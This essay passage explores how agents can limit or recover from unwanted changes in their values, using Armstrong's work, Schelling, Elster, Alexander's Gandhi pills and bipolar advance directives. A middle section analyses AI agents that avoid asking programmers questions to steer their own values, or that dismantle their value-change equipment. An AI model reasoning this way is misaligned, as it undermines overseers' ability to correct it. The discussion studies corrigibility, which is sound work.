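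Under this measure, the total change can also exceed the sum of the steps. The farmer scores the quarry at 9, so *d*(*V*, *W*) is again only 1. But the woman of thirty scores the quarry at 0, so *d*(*U*, *W*) is 10, even though each step was only 1. With ordinary distances, two steps of one mile can't leave anybody more than two miles from home. Since she can't track the total by adding up the steps, she has to measure from her original values each time.

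Distance in this sense depends on what the agent has the power to do. If the woman owned no hill and could affect nothing else, every distance in the example would be zero. By this measure, a man with no power or prospect of it has barely moved if he comes to admire tyranny. If he then unexpectedly inherits a country, the distance increases sharply although his values haven't changed. Anyone who uses the measure as a safeguard should therefore calculate it for the power an agent might one day have.

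The resources each good requires also matter when judging how far values have moved. One of Armstrong's readers imagined future agents who devote all their resources to producing units of pleasure rather than units of eudaimonia, or flourishing. If a unit of pleasure takes a thousandth of the resources that a unit of flourishing does, the reader suggested, the agents' values are probably very distant from ours. If it takes a millionth, their values could still be close to ours, because even people who much prefer flourishing might choose pleasure at that ratio.

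A limit such as "three units" also needs a fixed scale, because doubling all the scores in *U* doubles the distance without changing what the woman would choose. Dividing the distance by the gap between her best and worst scores helps, but the result then depends on how bad the worst outcome is. If she could also poison the whole valley, and scored that at −990, the gap would be 1,000, and losing the forest to a quarry would count as a move of 1 per cent.

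Kaj Sotala, the reader who pictured his values as a hundred coordinates of which only ten were important, thought the real difficulty was choosing a measure. He mentioned Jaccard distance, which is the proportion of two people's combined values that only one of them holds. If two friends share ten values and one takes up thirty hobbies for their own sake, the distance between them is 75 per cent, even though nothing has gone wrong. Sotala suspected that people really fear changes that violate their meta-values about which of their values must stay the same.

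Armstrong's measure handles the hobbies well, as long as they don't take much away from anything the agent originally valued. It expresses Sotala's distinction less well. Because it produces a single total, it can require a particular value to stay fixed only if *U* gives that value overwhelming weight.

### Zones, speed limits and fixed cores

The woman in the earlier example approves of any move of one unit but would reject, at the start, any self more than three units away. A fixed zone around her starting point stops her at 3, as long as she keeps measuring from 0. If she redraws the zone around each new self, it no longer limits how far she can move in total.

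A zone also blocks any improvement outside it. Reducing Suffering's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* observes that medieval European peasants might be horrified by modern irreligion, sexual equality and tolerance. A zone drawn around their values might have blocked all three.

Armstrong's penalty is less strict than a fixed limit, but its effect depends on how it grows with distance. Suppose each further step appeals to an agent with a strength of 6. If the penalty is one point per unit of distance, every step adds 1 to the penalty and the agent never stops. If the penalty is the square of the distance, successive steps add 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the agent stops at a distance of 3. A moral argument with a strength of 20 would take the agent to 10, so the rising penalty allows progress when the case for it is strong enough. Unfortunately, a temptation with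 a strength of 20 would take the agent just as far.

A speed limit does not stop a slow sequence of changes. At one unit a year, she reaches 10 in ten years without breaking the rule. But it does catch sudden change, such as the overnight conversion that Mele's manipulators produce, and it gives passing moods time to wear off. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, argue that AI systems built on people's moral judgements should follow legitimate changes in those judgements and ignore shifts that come from inattention or bias. A crude way to do this is to act on the average of one's values over the past year, so that two weeks of fury count for about 4 per cent. Averaging does not filter out a lasting bias, such as the one a large inheritance gives a former socialist.

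A limit on how fast an agent's values can change still allows moral progress, but the progress may come too late. If a plantation heir's values must move ten units before he rejects slavery, and the limit is one unit a decade, he would need a century to get there, so he and his son would both die slave-owners.

Sotala's picture suggests a different arrangement, in which the agent holds its ten important values fixed and lets the other ninety change freely. If the agent has sorted its values correctly, a slow sequence of changes to the ninety can continue forever without doing harm, but any sequence that would alter the ten fails at the first step.

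Even if an agent fixes a core of values, somebody has to interpret it. Many American slave-owners professed that all men are created equal. Later generations made a great moral advance by keeping that sentence and changing their minds about whom it covered. But people can also narrow the meaning of "men", "harm" or "consent" a little at a time. If the agent also fixes every interpretation, it freezes most of what it cares about.

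Choosing the wrong core is also harmful, and the peasants would presumably have included their faith in theirs. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that the harm could become enormous with artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by such systems and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. That would be very good if the agenda were humane, but it would leave very little chance to correct a mistake.

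An agent unsure of its values might therefore put only the conditions for revising them into the core. Germany's constitution does something similar by letting parliament amend most of its articles but forbidding any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity or of democracy. A person might resolve always to hear the other side and to keep some friends who disagree with her. Such a core protects the agent's means of noticing that its values have become bad, whereas a zone restricts which values it can reach. The core contains less that could be wrong, but it also rules out less, so a person can hear the other side every week for thirty years and still become a fanatic.

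Another suggestion, from Armstrong (2019) in *Synthesising divergent preferences*, is to avoid discarding any preference completely. When two preferences conflict, he would keep the losing one in a very weakened form. The weakened preference will make little difference to most decisions, and he thinks the worst outcomes with AI mostly involve goals that are too simple. This would help the person who drops her concern for human cultures because a vision of the future charms her, since a trace of the old concern would remain and could count against the vision. But the rule also protects bad values. A reformed slave-owner would have to keep a faint preference for owning slaves, which might decide what he does whenever his other values were evenly balanced.

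### Fixing the values that govern change

An agent needs something to hold it to whichever limit it chooses. The woman at 3 will find the step to 4 attractive and the limit rather old-fashioned, but she will stop if she still holds a meta-value against going further. An appealing approach is therefore to let ordinary values change and fix only the meta-values.

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish meta-preferences, which are about what preferences to have, from "preference-change preferences", which are about how preferences form. For instance, someone may object to subliminal advertising even when it leaves her with a taste she doesn't mind having.

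But experience can change meta-values just as it changes other values. Suppose the woman comes to prize spontaneity as she moves from 0 to 3. She may well respect limits less by then, and she could drop the rule against going past 3 in a single step that she approves of. She could add a higher rule against dropping rules, but however many levels she adds, nothing protects the top one. Franklin and colleagues themselves mention a third level, people's wish for their ethics to be consistent, which is a preference about how to settle conflicts between preferences.

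In practice, meta-values may be steadier than ordinary values, if only because daily life seldom tests them. An agent that relies on this is assuming something about its own psychology. That may be reasonable for many people, but it becomes riskier the longer the agent lives and the more easily it can rewrite itself.

An agent that fixes its meta-values must also choose which ones to fix. Franklin and colleagues point out that the usual conditions for an idealised self, such as full information and freedom from pressure, are themselves meta-preferences. Someone who feels that his true preferences emerge when he is moved or excited would not accept that his calm self has the final say. They add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. A man who loves his noisy family and vaguely wishes he were more detached has no obvious reason to give that wish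 priority.

*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (Armstrong, 2018) proposes a method for an AI system to use when such attitudes conflict. Each value has a weight and can endorse or oppose other values. The method puts the values in some order and adjusts each weight in turn, according to whether earlier values endorse or oppose that value. Each endorsement or opposition counts in proportion to the earlier value's adjusted weight, and no weight can fall below zero. Since the order is arbitrary, the method averages over all possible orders.

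Suppose a man raised in a strict church has two meta-values, trusting argument over tradition, with a weight of 6, and trusting tradition over argument, with a weight of 4. Each fully opposes the other. If argument comes first, it keeps its 6 and tradition falls to 0. If tradition comes first, it keeps its 4 and argument falls to 6 − 4 = 2. Averaging the two orders gives 4 for argument and 2 for tradition. Both survive with less weight, and the ratio of argument to tradition rises from 1.5 to 2.

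This gives the man an answer to his inner conflict, but it doesn't show that either side is right. Armstrong says of the mathematics that "there is no real insight here". He was aiming for an adequate result, meaning one that isn't disastrous by the person's current values and that respects any strong value or meta-value unless the others strongly conflict with it.

In *A theory of human values*, Armstrong (2019) also lets meta-values alter the method itself, which brings back the original problem. He says that heavily weighted meta-preferences could replace his procedure with a completely different one, while lightly weighted ones would only adjust it. He concedes that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. He compares the procedure to a racing car that a person begins with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, and that an AI then finishes designing. He expects the procedure to change a great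 deal and hopes its starting point will send it in the right direction.

A reader replied that many people have terrible meta-preferences. For example, a man might be certain that he should never reconsider anything his leader has told him. Armstrong answered that in such cases he would give more weight to the person's ordinary preferences. That is sensible, but it requires someone to decide which meta-preferences are terrible. The man would disagree that his are, and anyone who overrules him is applying a meta-value of their own.

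Armstrong's scheme also keeps the result closer to its starting point by counting only preferences that a person has, or would have, in reasonable situations. He adds this limit because drugs or brain surgery could get people to endorse almost anything. People's views about strange situations still count if they form those views in ordinary ones. The preferences of a vastly wiser self don't count directly, since becoming that self would be highly unusual, but a person's current wish to become more like that self can count.

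No weighting resolves simple defiance. Armstrong notes that many people, if told what their values are, would decide on principle that their values must be something else. He isn't sure this matters much. If a defiant teenager would object equally to every answer, his objection gives no reason to prefer one answer to another.

An outside authority can keep a rule in force after the person has stopped caring about it. Franklin and colleagues cite the draft European AI Act of 2021, which prohibited AI systems from using subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. A user already won over by such a system couldn't repeal the law, but legislators could, and their values change too.

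### Removing the motive to steer

An agent that can foresee how an experience will change its values can choose its experiences accordingly. In Armstrong's example, a person has no view about liposuction. She will oppose it if the description she hears begins by saying that lazy people can cheat this way, and favour it if the description begins by saying that efficient people can optimise this way. An AI system that has to serve whatever she ends up valuing could pick the description that makes its job easier.

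Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, examines the same temptation in an agent that learns its values by asking people. In his example, borrowed from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, the agent gives a 50 per cent chance each to the view that baking cakes is good and the view that killing people is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which view is right before it acts. Each cake or death scores one point if the corresponding view is correct.

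Suppose the agent judges the future by its present, divided values. If it asks, half the time it will learn that cake is right and bake one, which scores 0.5 by its present values. The other half of the time it will cause three deaths, which scores 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and score 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. This is a small-scale version of the argument for freezing values, because the agent gives its later self a lower score for acting on values it doesn't yet have.

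A better design scores each possible future by the values the agent would have in that future. Asking is then worth 1 in one case and 3 in the other, an average of 2, so the agent asks.

The improvement fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will choose cake. Asking would let it make one cake and score 1, but it can score 1.5 by causing three deaths without asking, so it again avoids the question. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would give up other things to be told what it already expects to hear. People do the same when they consult the friend who always says yes, or skip a film about slaughterhouses because they suspect it would put them off meat.

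Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give a moral view later must equal the probability it gives that view now. This applies van Fraassen's Reflection principle to values. The agent's confidence that cake is right can change from 50 per cent to 0 or 100, as long as it considers the two outcomes equally likely. If it is sure that the answer will be cake, it must already be sure that cake is right, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet.

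An agent can meet this condition and still have a reason to avoid hearing its programmers' answer. Suppose it doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to produce three of, and expects the programmers to say that the harder option is the right one. Cake and death are still equally likely to be right, so the condition holds. But the agent expects to score 1 if it hears the answer and 1.5 if it doesn't. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold conditional on any fact. He admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent, and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

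His "indifferent" agent is cruder and easier to specify. It starts with values *u* and will switch to values *v* when it receives a signal. At that moment its total utility becomes

*v* − *E*(*v* | *u* → *v*) + *E*(*u* | *u* → *u*)

plus any constants left over from earlier switches. The agent gives up the amount it expects to get by its new values, and in exchange receives the amount it would have expected by its old values if the signal had failed. To give that last quantity a meaning, Armstrong includes a tiny chance that the signal really does fail, permanently.

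Suppose the agent expects 10 by its old values, *u*, if they stay the same. If it would expect 50 by its new values, *v*, its expected total after the switch is 50 − 50 + 10 = 10. If it would expect only 2, the total is 2 − 2 + 10 = 10. It therefore has no reason to cause the change, to prevent it or to prefer one new set of values to another. After the change, the amounts subtracted and added are constants that don't affect its choices, so it pursues *v* as fully as it used to pursue *u*.

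This solves the problem of rigging neatly, but it has drawbacks that Armstrong largely acknowledges. An agent that doesn't care whether its values change has no reason to maintain the equipment that changes them, and may take it apart if it needs the materials. It may also build other agents without the equipment. It will give up anything its later self might value for the slightest gain now, as a woman might spend her future child's school fees on a slightly better seat at the opera. Viganò demands the opposite, that people protect what their later selves will need.

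Indifference also doesn't limit how far an agent's values can move. It stops the agent from steering the change and leaves that to whoever sends the signals. Armstrong says that the much larger task is to make the agent end up with good values, and that the agent should still resist changes that don't come through the approved route.

Adding a penalty for distance from its original values to the indifferent agent's own goals would end its indifference. The agent would then have a reason to avoid questions whose answers might move its values, which is what the scheme was meant to remove. The two remedies are compatible only if something other than the agent applies the penalty, such as a designer who decides which signals to send.

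A person has no designer, but she can partly make up for this by letting someone with no stake in the outcome choose what she reads. For example, she could ask a friend for the best case on each side of the argument about fish. She still has to decide whether to read what the friend sends, and if she has resolved not to move too far from her current values, she has a motive not to read it.

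## How can an agent arrange a way back from values it would reject?

Someone who reads everything a fair-minded friend sends her may still end up with values that she would have rejected on reflection. A limit on how far her values can move would have to stop her before she got there. She could also arrange in advance for something to bring her back if she goes wrong. This is a conditional safeguard, which leaves her values alone until some condition holds.

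A simple model with invented numbers gives an idea of what a way back is worth. Suppose that an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling into a trap, and that nobody ever gets out of one. The chance of staying free for 100 years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so about 63 per cent of agents fall into a trap within a century. Now suppose that every trapped agent also has a 9 per cent chance each year of returning to values it would have accepted. The share of agents in traps, *p*, settles at the point where as many agents enter as leave:

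0.01 × (1 − *p*) = 0.09 × *p*

So *p* is 0.01/0.10, or 10 per cent, however long the agents live.

The way back doesn't prevent agents from falling into traps: about 63 per cent still do so at least once in the first century, and each stay lasts 11 years on average. In that time a landowner could sell the estates he once meant to give away, and he wouldn't get them back by recovering his ideals. But doubling the chance of return lowers the long-run share of agents in traps to about 5 per cent, exactly as halving the chance of entry would. An agent that can't reduce its chance of entering a trap can therefore do as well by increasing its chance of recovery, provided it does nothing irreversible in the meantime.

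The model's assumption that escape is as likely in the twentieth year as in the first is optimistic. A cult member who loses her old friends one by one probably finds leaving harder every year. Because someone in a trap has no motive to leave, the 9 per cent has to come from luck, other people or something she arranged beforehand.

### The four parts of a safeguard

*The intimate contest for self-command*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), begins with a passage from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his men stop their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. Spinoza, quoted in Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), thought it sensible of Ulysses to thank his men afterwards for refusing to untie him despite his orders and threats.

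We can describe any conditional safeguard by four parts:

1. The trigger is the event that sets it off.
2. The judge is whoever decides that this event has happened.
3. The response is what follows.
4. The canceller is whoever can call it off.

For Ulysses, the trigger is coming within earshot of the Sirens. His crew judge when that happens and respond by keeping him tied up. Nobody can cancel the arrangement while the singing lasts, because only Ulysses wants to and his crew can't hear his orders.

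Ulysses had an easier problem than most agents who expect their values to change. He knew roughly where the danger began and ended, and that his usual preferences would return once the ship had passed. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) gives similar examples of people whose preferences alternate, such as a man who asks for a hotel room without a television. He knows he will want to watch the late film, and by morning he will be glad he couldn't. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) discusses the traditional view that people bind themselves by making a decision while calm to prevent emotional ones later.

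The middle-aged Russian is as calm as he was as a young socialist, and probably calmer. He isn't acting on a passing impulse, so his old values won't return when it fades. A safeguard against temptation only has to hold until the person's old values return, but a safeguard against a lasting change of values has to work even if they never do.

People use many of the same methods in both cases. *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of Elster's 2000 book, lists passion, inconsistency over time and preference change among the things people protect themselves against. To do so, they remove options, penalize them, delay them or avoid learning about them. All of these methods restrict what the later self can do without changing what he wants. The Russian's document may protect the land, but he still wants it back. A safeguard counts as a way back only if it gets the later self to reexamine his values,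 or interrupts whatever is changing them while somebody still can.

### Five ways to arrange one

The table describes five common safeguards by their four parts.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Judge | Response | Canceller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | The agent announces a major step | Nobody, since the calendar settles it | Postpones the step | Whoever made the rule |
| Trial change | The review date arrives | The agent as it then is, or an outsider | Ends the change unless the judge renews it | The agent, if it can drop the review |
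| Trusted person's veto | The agent proposes a step on an agreed list | The trusted person | Blocks the step | The trusted person |
| Forfeited stake | The agent crosses an agreed line | Whoever holds the stake | Costs the agent the stake | The holder |
| Written reasons | A set date, or the loss of a listed value | The later self | Reopens the question | The later self |

Waiting periods are the least intrusive safeguard. Schelling gives the examples of legislatures that require two readings of a bill and offices that issue marriage licences only in the daytime. Elster's *Ulises revisitado* describes similar delays in constitutions. In Norway, one parliament must propose an amendment and another adopt it, while in Sweden two successive parliaments must pass it. A delay protects against any impulse that fades before the delay ends. If half of the remaining passing enthusiasms fade every two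 weeks, only one in sixteen will survive an eight-week wait. But a wait tests only how long a change lasts, and values that trap an agent tend to last. A convert who spends the eight weeks among other converts will be more certain by the end.

In a trial change, the agent adopts a new way of life for a fixed period and returns to the old one unless it decides otherwise. A woman might take a year's leave to live in a religious community, keeping her job and her flat. The default matters because if she does nothing on the review date, she returns home, whereas she would stay if she had resigned and sold the flat. The most likely failure is that the community has already changed her by the time she reviews the decision, so that she renews without hesitation. Spending a month at home before deciding, or letting somebody else decide, would help.

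Review dates also come too late if the arrangement collapses first. Elster mentions the Polish constitution of 1791, which provided for an extraordinary assembly to revise it every 25 years but lasted only two. The Polish constitution of 1921 had a similar provision and also ended before its first review. Under Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776, voters elected a Council of Censors every seven years to examine the constitution and propose amendments. Even on that schedule, someone who joined a cult could spend seven years in it before a review.

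A trusted person can respond to things that no rule anticipated. Schelling imagines a guardian with authority over his bank account and car keys, who could even have him held down. A guardian might abuse these powers, but it is probably more common for the guardian's values to change too. The Russian's wife has lived in the same house and on the same income for twenty years, and she may also want to keep the estates by now. Several guardians are safer than one. If each has a 20 per cent chance of changing along with the agent, a majority of three will do so only about 10 per cent of the time. This assumes that they change independently, so they shouldn't all be friends.

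A stake gives the later self a reason to stop that doesn't depend on the value under threat. Schelling points out that a bet with a real friend mainly risks the friend's respect, while a large bet with anyone else is hard to enforce, so it may help to hand the money to a third party. The agent has to stake something the later self will still care about. Some weight-loss programmes make clients forfeit money to whatever organisation they most dislike. If the young Russian had pledged a forfeit to a league of landlords, by fifty he would have seen it as a donation to a good cause. Simply losing the money is a safer penalty, since money is useful under almost any set of values, though the loss would mean little to someone who had chosen to live in poverty.

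The holder of the stake must also be able to tell when the agent has forfeited it. Anyone can see whether a man has eaten meat, but he can stop caring about animals without telling anybody, and he has a motive to keep quiet if he would lose money by admitting it.

Written reasons are the weakest of the five and the only one aimed directly at the later self's values. Before a change, the agent writes down what it cares about and why, and which kinds of change it would accept. The later self has to answer this point by point before acting on its new values. This makes it compare its values with the ones it started with, which Armstrong's local stopping conditions don't require. The list of acceptable changes also makes it harder to claim afterwards that whatever happened was growth. But a cult convert will have an answer to every point, and other people can ignore the letter. Having to send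 the answers to a trusted person would make ignoring it less tempting.

### Gandhi's fence

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) combines a stake with a line in a case where each small change makes the next easier to accept. Even $1 million won't persuade Gandhi to take the pill that would make him want to kill. Then someone offers him the same sum to take a pill that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. That seems a good bargain, because he will still be about as peaceful as anyone alive, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives. After he takes the pill, he gets the same offer again.

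On reflection, the original Gandhi might decide to take five pills and stop, because he is sure that at 95 per cent of his present reluctance to kill he would still live by his ideals. But 95-per-cent Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, and he finds the original a little self-righteous. He wouldn't want to become a murderer, but he thinks 90 per cent would be fine. If each Gandhi is comfortable with a version of himself who is five points less reluctant, he ends up a murderer. He is in the same position as the woman who approves of every one-unit move, except that he is also paid to take the pills.

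Gandhi could refuse the first pill, but then he would turn down a million dollars to avoid a change nobody would notice. Alexander suggests a Schelling fence, which is a commitment to stop at a Schelling point, here an arbitrary point that takes on special importance as a dividing line. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust himself to keep the oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth.

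This safeguard is well designed in several respects. The friend can count pills, so it will be clear when the penalty is due. The pills affect only Gandhi's attitude to killing, so he will mind losing his possessions as much as before. And the friend can refuse to cancel the arrangement, at least while Gandhi is too peaceful to threaten him.

The stake also has to be large enough. Suppose that 95-per-cent Gandhi is offered $5 million to take five more pills and barely minds the effect on his character. The threat of losing possessions worth $4 million to him won't stop him. Once the friend has destroyed them, 90-per-cent Gandhi will have nothing to stop him from taking more pills. It would be better for the friend to destroy the possessions one at a time, so that a Gandhi who had crossed the line would still lose something with each further pill.

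If 95-per-cent Gandhi can see that taking the sixth pill would lead to taking all of them, he may need no stake, because he still hates the idea of mass murder. But his belief that he can build another fence weakens this one. Alexander remarks that 95-per-cent Gandhi is eager to use the same strategy to hold himself at 90, and if he expects it to work, the sixth pill looks safe again.

Alexander's other example shows why the choice of line matters. He is playing a computer game and wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes always seem worth it, and at 12:10 so do another ten. He can stop if he treats midnight as the only credible stopping point, because his choice is then between going to bed and playing all night. If he found 12:10 equally credible, he would have no reason to stop at midnight. By the same reasoning, zero pills is a better line for Gandhi than five because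 few other numbers are as special, though he would have to give up $5 million for it.

### False alarms

Few changes of values come from taking pills that a friend can count. Any other trigger will sometimes miss a bad change and sometimes go off for a good one, and these false alarms are more common than one might expect. Suppose an agent's earlier self would, on reflection, reject 10 per cent of its changes. A trigger catches 90 per cent of these bad changes but also goes off for 20 per cent of the good ones. Out of 100 changes, it goes off for 9 of the 10 bad ones and 18 of the 90 good ones, so only a third of its alarms are correct.

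An agent that reversed every change that set off the alarm would therefore undo two good changes for each bad one. It would do better to run a second, independent test first. If that test has the same error rates, it will confirm about 8 of the 9 bad changes and between 3 and 4 of the good ones, so about 69 per cent of the changes that fail both tests will be bad. This suggests that a first alarm should lead to a small step, such as a pause or a long talk with a friend, and that reversal should wait for a second alarm. Independent tests are hard to find, though. If a man's mother and brother dislike his new religion for the same reasons, their objections amount to little more than one test.

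The experiment by Keswani and colleagues gives some idea of how unsteady people's moral judgements are even when little has happened to them. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, including six that appeared twice in every session, with the details rearranged so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart.

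Participants who faced the same choice at different times changed their answers between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the choice. They changed them more often when each patient had several points in their favour. People who took longer to decide were, if anything, slightly less consistent.

Suppose a safeguard used six such questions to detect a change of values, and each answer had a 10 per cent chance of differing from the person's usual one for no good reason. At least one answer would differ 47 per cent of the time, so a trigger that went off at any difference would be useless. Requiring the same answer to differ in two sessions running would reduce the rate of false alarms to about 6 per cent, though the rate could be higher if tiredness or a bad week affected both sessions.

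Repeating the questions doesn't reveal why someone has changed. Keswani and colleagues sorted participants by how steady their answers were and how steady the pattern behind those answers was. The 147 who were steady in both ways tended to rely more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they really thought, or tired and looking for a shortcut. Another 153 were unsteady in both ways and gave the features noticeably different weights from one session to the next. The researchers conclude that even repeated choices can't show why a particular person changed, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well, which gives some support to the letter in the drawer.

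The study tested ordinary people on imaginary decisions over a period of days, so it provides little evidence about large, slow changes, which may well be easier to detect. Anyone who knew the Russian at 25 and at 50 could see without a questionnaire that he had changed. They would still need to find out whether he had learned something or merely grown fond of the income, and his choices would look the same in both cases.

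### The later self wants it gone

A trapped agent will see a working safeguard as an obstacle, and it can dismantle the safeguard because it remembers how it built it. Suppose, in the earlier model, that each trapped agent has a 9 per cent chance of returning in any year and a 1 per cent chance of dismantling its safeguard, after which it never returns. About 8 per cent of agents will be permanently trapped after 100 years, and about 60 per cent after 1,000. This risk hardly matters over an ordinary lifespan, but an agent that expects to live much longer has to worry more about who can cancel the safeguard than about how often it works.

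The law does little to help people bind themselves. Schelling noted in 1982 that an American could check into a "fat farm" to lose weight but couldn't legally bind the management to keep him there once he asked to leave. He could agree to pay only if the management succeeded, but he couldn't sue afterwards for being let go. A binding promise needs a second party, who can always release the person who made it. Someone who makes a promise to himself is his own second party, so he can release himself whenever he wants. Schelling calls such a promise a vow, a term he credits to the legal scholar Charles Fried.

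A person can get round this by finding a second party that has its own reason to enforce the commitment. A man who thinks he needs discipline and new surroundings can join the army, which will hold him to his contract because it wants soldiers. But most vows are of no interest to anyone else, so if Schelling vows to do twenty push-ups before breakfast, no one will bother to check. He considers paying informers, but objects that this would make a private resolution rather like a criminal law. Anyone who profits when the agent breaks her vow would also profit from a false accusation.

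Elster once described some democratic institutions, including independent central banks and regular elections, as ways in which a society binds itself, but in *Ulises revisitado* he concludes that he took this idea too seriously. A man who fears that he will squander an inheritance can buy a certificate that he can't cash for a year, and the bank will enforce the terms even if he changes his mind. Apart from a few international bodies, no outside party can do this for a society. Its members can always act outside the constitution, and sometimes they can remove its protections without breaking its rules. Elster points out that the article of the German constitution that lists the protected clauses doesn't list itself, so that article is not itself protected from amendment.

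A person can arrange a way back from values they would reject more easily than a society can, because their bank, spouse and stubborn friends can refuse to go along with the change, but an agent powerful enough to ignore all of them would not have this advantage.

A safeguard may last longer if it is a little easier to escape, because a later self who has a lawful way to reopen the question has less reason to destroy the whole arrangement. Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848, thought it less dangerous to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government eternal. He compared the French to lunatics whom one shouldn't tie up, in case the ropes drive them into a rage.

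### When the later self has learned something

The historian Jens Arup Seip told Elster that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this is too strong, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially self-binding. After Louis XVI threatened the French assembly with troops in 1789, the constitution of 1791, which he had no part in deciding, forbade him to bring any within about 59 kilometres of the assembly without its consent. Similarly, if 51 per cent of an assembly favour strong property rights and expect to lose their majority, they can write those rights into the constitution and require 67 per cent to remove them. Elster also finds some cases of self-binding, such as the Hungarian assembly that set up a court with the power to strike down parliament's own laws. In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies* (2009), he says that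 binding oneself and binding others each capture part of the truth, but neither description is adequate alone. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on the subject, argues that the objection about binding others rests on a confusion about what commitment is.

Whether or not Seip's remark is right about constitutions, it fits the young Russian uncomfortably well. The 51 per cent give up nothing they want, and neither does he, since he never wanted to keep the land. The whole loss falls on the man he will be at fifty, who wasn't consulted.

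A later self's gratitude may not justify overriding an earlier self's wishes. Schelling considers a scene from an old film of *Moby Dick* in which a blacksmith has to cauterise Captain Ahab's stump with a hot iron. Ahab begs to be spared, but three sailors hold him down, and he later bears them no grudge. Schelling first thought this an easy case, since in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors. Then he noticed that if they had hurt someone else to save his life, his thanks wouldn't prove that they had done right. The Ahab who recovers is in much the same position, because the pain is over and he has the benefit. Schelling concludes that he can't weigh the pain against the life and is simply siding with the Ahab who wants to live.

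Gratitude is even weaker evidence when a safeguard restores someone's values. The restored self will approve of the restoration because it has its old values back, even if losing them had been an improvement. This is Harman's problem about later gladness, except that the gladness comes from regaining old values instead of acquiring new ones.

In some cases the later self plainly knows better. Schelling imagines a man who has arranged to pay a forfeit if anyone sees him smoking. The man then learns that he is terminally ill, or that someone has invented harmless tobacco, and reasonably wants to smoke. *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People* (2018) gives the example of an employee who has agreed not to disparage her employer. She may later form deep convictions about the place where she spends most of her time, but the agreement stops her from sharing them.

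The "wrong" self may also be the first to act. Schelling worries that if the law enforced vows, Mr Hyde could use it to stop Dr Jekyll from moving to a town where Hyde would have nobody to play with. Similarly, a cult could have each new member name the leader as her trusted person. Schelling reports Elster's suggestion that we side with whichever self plans ahead, since the drinker usually thinks only of the next drink. This may work for drink, but it doesn't work for changes of values, where both sides can plan, as 95-per-cent Gandhi does when he wants a fence of his own.

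Schelling asks whether anyone could design a way out of a commitment that is meant to be inescapable. His best suggestion comes from a contract that allows someone to lock him up until he has gone thirty days without smoking. If he screams to be let out, an inspector finds out why, and he stays locked up if he only wants a cigarette. We could extend this into a rule that releases the later self when its old values, together with what it now knows, would favour release. The rule would clearly release the dying smoker. It may also release the employee, if she always valued honesty and has since discovered what the firm does.

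This rule fails the heir to a slave plantation if he had all the facts from the start and his values have since changed. An inspector who applied his old values would send him back to managing the plantation. A safeguard has to eventually let him keep his new values, even if he would never have approved of them under his old ones. Schelling touches on this when he asks how many later selves must endorse an earlier decision before they make a quorum. One answer is to let the safeguard lapse once the later self has held its new values for a fixed number of years and has answered the earlier self's written reasons.

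Any such number is a compromise. If trapped agents have a 9 per cent chance of returning in each year that the safeguard lasts, and none after that, a safeguard that lapses after three years leaves about 75 per cent of them trapped for good. A twenty-year safeguard would reduce this to about 15 per cent, but the heir would then have to keep owning slaves for twenty years after realizing that it was wrong.

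## What happens when people bind their later selves?

Nobody seems to have run a trial of anything like the young Russian's document, which he wrote to bind a calm and settled later self. But people do bind their later selves in other ways. Some psychiatric patients ask in advance for treatment they expect to refuse during an episode of illness, and some smokers and savers guard against ordinary temptation by putting up money they will lose if they give in. People who ask in writing for euthanasia in case they develop advanced dementia are preparing for something closer to a lasting change of values. In 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on what a doctor may do with such a request.

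### Asking for treatment in advance

During a manic episode, a woman with bipolar disorder may spend her savings, hardly sleep and refuse all treatment because she has never felt better. Two months later she is well again and horrified. Between episodes, she can use a self-binding directive to instruct her clinicians to treat her next time even if she refuses, and to describe the signs that should prompt them to act.

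*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports on an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in 2017. Of the 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77 per cent favoured self-binding, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent were against it.

The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 of these people gave in their own words. Of these, 82 per cent were in favour, but the first figure measures support better because neutral people were only half as likely as supporters to give a usable reason.

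Of the 463 supporters who gave reasons, 411 said that illness distorts their thinking. One described wanting to die when depressed and not wanting to at other times. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as ensuring treatment (58 people), or more control over their own lives (36). Supporters mostly thought the choices they make when ill are not really theirs, which is a stronger claim than that those choices turn out badly.

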